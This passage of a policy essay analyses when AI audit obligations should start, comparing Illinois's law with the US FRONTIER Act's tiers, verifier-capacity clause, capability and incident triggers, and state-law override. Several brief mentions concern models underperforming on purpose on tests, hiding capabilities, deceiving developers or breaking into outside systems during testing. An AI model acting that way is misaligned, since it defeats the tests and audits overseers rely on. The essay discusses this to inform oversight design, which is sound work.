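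Illinois will require its first audits about eighteen months after the governor signed the law. If hacking ability made another advance of that size every eight months, there would be two more between the signing and the first required audits. Progress may not continue at that pace, but the comparison shows how much can change during an ordinary preparation period. *Radical Optionality*, which argues that governments should build their capacity to regulate AI now, makes the same point when it says that AI advances "can be measured in months".

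A long lead time changes the two-period calculation, because a law passed today averts little harm until it applies. If the lead time covers the whole first period, H is close to zero, although the company may improve its records early to prepare. The legislature still gains something by passing the law now, because it might not be able to do so later.

Faster progress also makes both mistakes worse. A test that a legislature names in a statute may be too easy by the time auditors use it, which lowers p. But more capable models can do more damage in the meantime, which raises H. The first effect favors waiting and the second favors acting at once, so someone who stresses only one of them will reach a one-sided recommendation.

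The solution is to put only requirements that will last in the statute. A duty to keep test records, give auditors access and report incidents within 72 hours will make sense for next year's models as well as this year's. The choice of cyberattack test will not, so it belongs in a document that can be revised within weeks. Illinois has partly done this by having auditors check developers against the developers' own frameworks. Developers can update these frameworks as their models improve, but they can also weaken them.

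Waiting for AI development to slow down is unlikely to help. If models change substantially every eight months, a two-year study will mostly describe models that their developers have already replaced. Studies of audit methods, such as how to verify that a company has disclosed all its models, will probably stay useful for longer than studies of what particular models can do.

### Whether early rules favour large companies

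A common objection to early regulation is that it protects companies that are already ahead, because compliance has fixed costs. A $1 million audit would barely affect a large developer, but it would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year. If a legislature imposes that cost while an industry is young, it may drive out small companies that would have become serious competitors.

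Large companies can also influence the rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US regulators, reports that earlier researchers considered AI regulation vulnerable to capture, in which the regulated companies gain control of the regulator's decisions. They can do this just by submitting so much technical material that officials depend on them to interpret it. An early audit law is particularly vulnerable to this because the leading developers know far more about testing their models than anyone else.

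The usual reply is that a legislature can limit the duty to large companies, as California, New York and Illinois have done with their $500 million revenue threshold. This answers the point about fixed costs quite well, because the direct cost of audits in Illinois will fall on the largest incumbents and not on a startup with $10 million in revenue.

The $500 million revenue threshold has side effects. A company just below it has a reason to stay there, although an audit costs too little to make this very tempting. Large customers might start to expect an audit from every supplier, including startups that the law exempts. A small developer could also build a dangerous model without having to be audited. Lowering the threshold would cover more such developers but would bring back the original objection.

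Regulatory capture is harder to prevent with a revenue threshold, because large developers can still shape the audit criteria. If auditors adopt the leading company's methods as the standard, a rival with a different but equally safe approach may have trouble passing. A public body could reduce this risk by writing the criteria itself and asking academics, smaller developers and critics to comment on them.

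Companies' responses to the Illinois law are mixed evidence for the objection that audits mainly protect large companies from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law, which fits the objection, but a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon campaigned against it. Supporters may expect to gain from uniform rules or public trust, while opponents may expect to pay for audits without gaining much.

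Delay doesn't clearly help small companies either. In two years, the leading developers are likely to have more money, more customers and more influence over legislators. They could use that influence to defeat an audit duty, or to get one that suits them.

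## Fixed dates, thresholds and triggers for starting an obligation

A legislature can pass an audit duty while it has the chance and have it begin later, once auditors and criteria have had time to improve. The starting rule, which decides when the duty begins, determines how long the public waits and who can prolong the wait.

Legislators have six main kinds of starting rule to choose from, and one law can combine several.

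| Starting rule | Who decides that it has been met | How companies or officials can game it | If it never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody, since the date is in the law | Companies prepare late and lobby for a postponement | The date always arrives, unless the legislature moves it |
| Size threshold | The developer's accounts and computing records, which a regulator can check | A developer stays just below the line | A small developer of a dangerous model remains exempt |
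| Duty without penalties at first | Nobody, since the law also dates the first fines | Companies do nothing until the fines begin | If the legislature keeps extending the period, the duty stays voluntary in practice |
| Audit capacity | The official who licenses or counts auditors | Officials license slowly, or companies hire the specialists away | The duty never starts |
| Model capability | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer | The developer uses weak tests, or the model hides its ability | No harm if the capability is absent, but a missed capability leaves the public unprotected |
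| Incident | Whoever classifies the event, usually the developer first | The developer reports late or calls the event minor | The duty waits for harm that may be too large to learn from |

A fixed date lets audit firms plan for the demand an obligation will create, and only the legislature can change that date. But the date arrives whether or not anyone is ready, as the EU found with its medical device rules.

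An initial period without penalties, like the year the EU gave providers of general-purpose models, limits the harm if an obligation starts too early. Companies have to do the work but are not fined for honest mistakes. To keep companies from ignoring the obligation during this period, a legislature could waive fines only for the failures that a first audit finds. A company that hired no auditor, or hid records from one, would still be fined.

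### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains every kind of starting rule in the table except the penalty-free period. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). It grew out of their much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

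The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties | When they begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Model reports on enactment; incident reports once the government opens a channel for them, due within 180 days |
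| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance | One year after enactment |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | One year after the government first licenses a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement" |

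A developer that enters a tier later has at least 90 days to comply. Most breaches carry penalties of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that went 100 days without hiring an auditor could owe $100 million. These penalties give developers a much stronger reason to meet the deadline than the Illinois fine does.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to write rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to need disclosure. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many licensed verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the AI industry.

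The House has not passed the bill, which was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The update may change the July text, but that text still shows how a starting rule can go wrong in a bill that many safety advocates admire.

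Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The quote comes from *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office that naturally leaves out the bill's opponents. Several of the supporters it quotes still asked for changes. AVERI, the audit research institute, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

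Critics have focused on those state laws. The bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. This ban has no start date, so it would apply from enactment, and it would not expire. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for verifiers would take years to set up, while states would lose their powers immediately.

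### Gaps in the size tiers

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as very large. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything. With no revenue, it would not even count as large, so it would need neither an audit nor an adequacy assessment. King would require a developer to meet only one of the two tests.

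Under the two tests, a developer could also be covered by state law but not by the federal bill. Suppose a frontier developer earns $1 billion a year but spends only $900 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require it to have an annual audit from 2028, because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill would not require an audit, and if the bill's override of state law covered the Illinois law, the developer would no longer have to be audited under either.

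The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, presumably because the sponsors expect training runs to keep growing. King worries that better methods could produce the same capabilities with less computing. If a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations today and better methods cut that to a quarter, a developer could build an equally capable model with 0.5 × 10^26 and have no obligations under the Act. King would let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, or extend the Act to any model that scores high enough on tests the Commerce Department chooses.

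### How the capacity clause can postpone the duty

Trade groups complained that Illinois would require developers to hire auditors who did not exist. The FRONTIER Act's capacity clause addresses this objection because the adequacy assessment cannot begin until at least one suitable verifier exists, although the Under Secretary decides when that condition is met.

Suppose Congress enacts the July text on 1 March 2027. In the middle column, the Under Secretary writes the rules on time and licenses the first verifier about three months later. In the last column, no verifier ever gets a licence.

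| Event | Prompt licensing | No licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Override of state laws begins | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Federal rules due | 28 August 2027 | 28 August 2027 |
| First verifier licensed | 1 December 2027 | Never |
| Large developers must follow a framework and have hired an auditor | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| First government report on the verifier market due | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028, reporting no licensed verifiers |
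| Very large developers must have hired a verifier | 1 December 2028 | Never |
| First adequacy report due, if the six-month limit runs from hiring | 1 June 2029 | Never |
| Redacted report published | 1 July 2029 | Never |

Each month's delay in issuing the first licence postpones the assessment by a month. Even if licensing is prompt, the public might wait two years and four months after enactment to read the first adequacy report, which supports Carson's estimate of "years". If no licence is issued, the assessment never becomes compulsory, even though the duty is in the statute.

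An administration that disliked the duty could leave the Under Secretary's post vacant or reject every applicant. A court might order the government to issue overdue rules, but the bill sets no deadline for deciding an application. A conscientious official could also cause a long delay. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it assesses. Today's tests can establish so little that an honest official might conclude that no applicant had such a plan.

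Firms may also hesitate to apply because a verifier loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which should attract some firms that would otherwise not apply.

The clause could also start the duty too soon, because one licensed verifier with room for one client is enough to trigger it. If six developers count as very large, all six must hire a verifier within a year of the first licence, even if five of them can't find one with room. More verifiers might get licences during that year, but the duty applies whether or not they do. The annual government report would measure the market much better than the capacity clause does, but nothing in the bill depends on the report's findings.

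The compliance audit's start date is more certain because it depends only on the date of enactment, and its auditors need no licence. However, a developer must publish its framework and hire its auditor by the same date, so an auditor hired that day may have no record of compliance to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, though the developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it.

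The override could temporarily leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now. If California's and New York's duties to follow a framework ended on 1 March 2027, the federal duty would not replace them for a year. Without the override, the Illinois audits would begin two months before the federal ones.

This gap exists only if the override applies to laws already passed, and the bill's text is unclear on this. King describes it as applying to new state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the override, and the bill forbids states to adopt or "enforce" such requirements. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, calls it a "bold bet" to displace those laws when the federal version might not survive review.

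### Capability and incident triggers

In most companies' safety frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model has reached a dangerous capability. The FRONTIER Act gives part of that decision to the verifier. If the verifier concludes that new abilities or changes to a model mean an earlier finding of adequate protection no longer holds, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days. If the danger is imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

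The capability trigger is better than waiting for the next scheduled report, since a developer might release several models before then. But it has no effect until a verifier has a licence and a client, so the trigger cannot operate while licensing is delayed. From enactment, however, the Secretary could use an emergency power to suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with or without a verifier's referral.

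Capability triggers also share the weaknesses of the tests behind them. If scoring 70% on a cyberattack test brought a model under the Act, a developer could leave that subject out of the model's training or report the lowest of several scores. A model might also underperform on purpose. King's proposal is therefore better suited to catching dangerous models below the computing threshold than to replacing that threshold.

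After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer. Incidents provide information that nobody had when the legislature wrote the law, and they are harder to dismiss than forecasts. But people can disagree about whether an event counts as an incident. The bill includes "loss of control" of a model without defining it, and includes a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose model broke into an outside system during testing could take a long time to decide whether it had to report the break-in.

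An incident trigger therefore needs other people who can report. The bill lets members of the public, presumably including employees, send confidential reports, but it doesn't protect those employees from being fired for it. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July text dropped the earlier draft's strong whistleblower protections. Restoring them would make the incident trigger more reliable and cost developers very little compared with an audit.

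### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

A duty can also begin in a loose form and become more exact later. In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared two kinds of legal command, rules and standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court or official settles the content of a standard afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Rules cost more to write because somebody must investigate the subject in advance. Standards cost more to use because companies need advice on what they mean and officials must decide each case separately. Kaplow concluded that a rule is better when the same question will come up often.

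Suppose a detailed rule for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks costs $3 million to write, and each assessment under it costs $300,000 less than under a broad standard. The rule pays for itself after ten assessments, which takes ten months if six developers are each assessed twice a year. If changes in models make the rule obsolete after eight months, it will have saved only $2.4 million over eight assessments, less than it cost. A rule about how to keep test records might last five years and, at the same saving per assessment, save $18 million over 60 assessments.

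How long a rule will last therefore matters as much as how often people will use it, which is another reason to settle rules about records before rules about tests.

Jonas Schuett and co-authors applied the same distinction to frontier AI in 2024. They recommended that governments start with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop and deploy models safely, and probably move towards specific rules over time. They assumed that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones. They made their recommendation conditional on regulators closely overseeing how developers interpret the principles, and on governments urgently building the capacity for that oversight.

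Without that oversight, the regulated companies supply the details themselves, as happened in the first audits of large online platforms, where EY measured Facebook against Facebook's own definitions. A legislature that starts with principles but gives the regulator no staff has followed only the less expensive part of the recommendation.

The FRONTIER Act follows the staged approach fairly closely. Its central standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, is very broad. Each verifier proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary reviews the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year. King considers this flexibility the bill's greatest strength. He expects verifiers to compete on quality because no developer wants an incompetent verifier.

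Competition could equally reward leniency, since developers choose their own verifiers. The government can revoke the licence of a verifier that does poor work, but only if it detects the problem. Carson similarly objects that developers would weigh the benefits and risks of releasing a model themselves, despite having a strong incentive to release it. The verifier's assessment checks that decision, but only once the capacity clause allows assessment to begin.

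### Which duties can harden first

Duties that describe what a company must do are ready to harden before duties that describe how safe its models must be. A reasonable order would be:

1. Record keeping. This should start before any audit, since an auditor cannot examine records that nobody kept. A developer that stores too much has wasted some disk space. The FRONTIER Act makes developers keep audit reports and the passages they redact, but it sets no general duty to keep test records.
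2. Publication and incident reports. These produce the evidence for later rules. The definition of an incident can start broad and become narrower if officials receive too many trivial reports.
3. Following one's own framework. The developer has already written the criteria. Minimum requirements should arrive at the same time or earlier, to keep developers from narrowing their promises first. The FRONTIER Act handles this well on paper, with minimum requirements due about six months before the frameworks.
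4. Compliance audits. These work better once developers have followed a framework for several months and have records to show for it.
5. Adequacy assessments. Verifiers need specialist staff and at least a rough agreement about which safety arguments are convincing.
6. Numerical limits on risk. A legislature could say, for example, that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than one in a million. Nobody can yet measure that chance well enough to tell whether a model is above or below the line.

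A wrong safety limit for models does more harm than a wrong reporting requirement. A limit that is too strict keeps useful models off the market, while one that is too loose lets a developer present a dangerous model as officially safe. Numerical limits on a developer's conduct, such as a 72-hour deadline, don't have this problem. The deadline may be slightly too long or too short, but everybody can tell whether the developer met it.

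The order has exceptions. Detailed requirements for securing model weights could come early because theft of the weights cannot be undone and security auditors already know how to check many of the controls.

A regulator also needs to know when practice has settled enough for a detailed rule. One method is to give two verifiers the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. A rule would only hide disagreement between verifiers, but if they regularly agree about, say, what counts as an adequate test of a filter against biological misuse, the regulator can turn their shared practice into a rule.

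### Review dates, expiry clauses and fallback dates

A review date makes officials reconsider a provision but leaves it in force if they do nothing. This suits duties that a legislature wants to keep and improve, but the review must be able to tighten a provision as well as loosen it. The FRONTIER Act's review of minimum requirements can do both, while its review of the size thresholds can only release developers from their duties.

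An expiry clause ends a provision unless somebody renews it, so the burden falls on whoever wants to keep it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order lapses after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. Expiry is sensible here because the power is severe and the evidence for using it is gathered in a hurry.

Expiry is riskier for the audit duty itself, because legislators would have to pass the duty again to keep it. In the earlier two-period example, a legislature had an 80% chance of passing a duty later. If renewal had the same odds, an expiry clause would lose a fifth of the duty's later benefit on average. Expiry suits numerical limits better, since an outdated limit can do harm and somebody should have to justify keeping it.

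The override of state laws is another good candidate for a fixed date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would last three years under the discussion draft. The July bill made it permanent but narrowed what it covered. If Congress restored the limit and enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, states would regain their powers on 1 March 2030. Developers would dislike the uncertainty. But those that wanted a single national system would have a reason to help make the federal one work, whereas under a permanent override they lose nothing if licensing stalls.

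A fallback date starts an obligation even if its trigger never occurs. The FRONTIER Act could start the adequacy assessment one year after the first licence or two years after enactment, whichever is earlier. The duty would still begin on 1 December 2028 with prompt licensing, and would begin on 1 March 2029 if no licence were issued.

The law would also have to specify who does the assessments if no licensed verifier exists on that day. Developers could hire an auditor who meets the bill's looser requirements for compliance audits. The bill already requires assessment reports to describe any limits on what the assessor could judge, and the first reports would probably list many. Alternatively, the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could do the first assessments. King says the center lacks regulatory authority, so Congress would have to grant that authority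 and pay for the staff. The discussion draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the center through the 2029 fiscal year.

AVERI's request suggests a fallback for the states too. Congress could let each state duty continue until the federal duty that replaces it applies. In the example, California's framework duty would end on 1 March 2028 instead of a year earlier. Illinois's audits would begin in January 2028, and the federal audit would replace them two months later. The overlap would be a small nuisance for developers, since a single audit could probably satisfy both laws. States could also require adequacy assessments until the federal ones began, so an Under Secretary who issued no licences could no longer prevent them nationwide.
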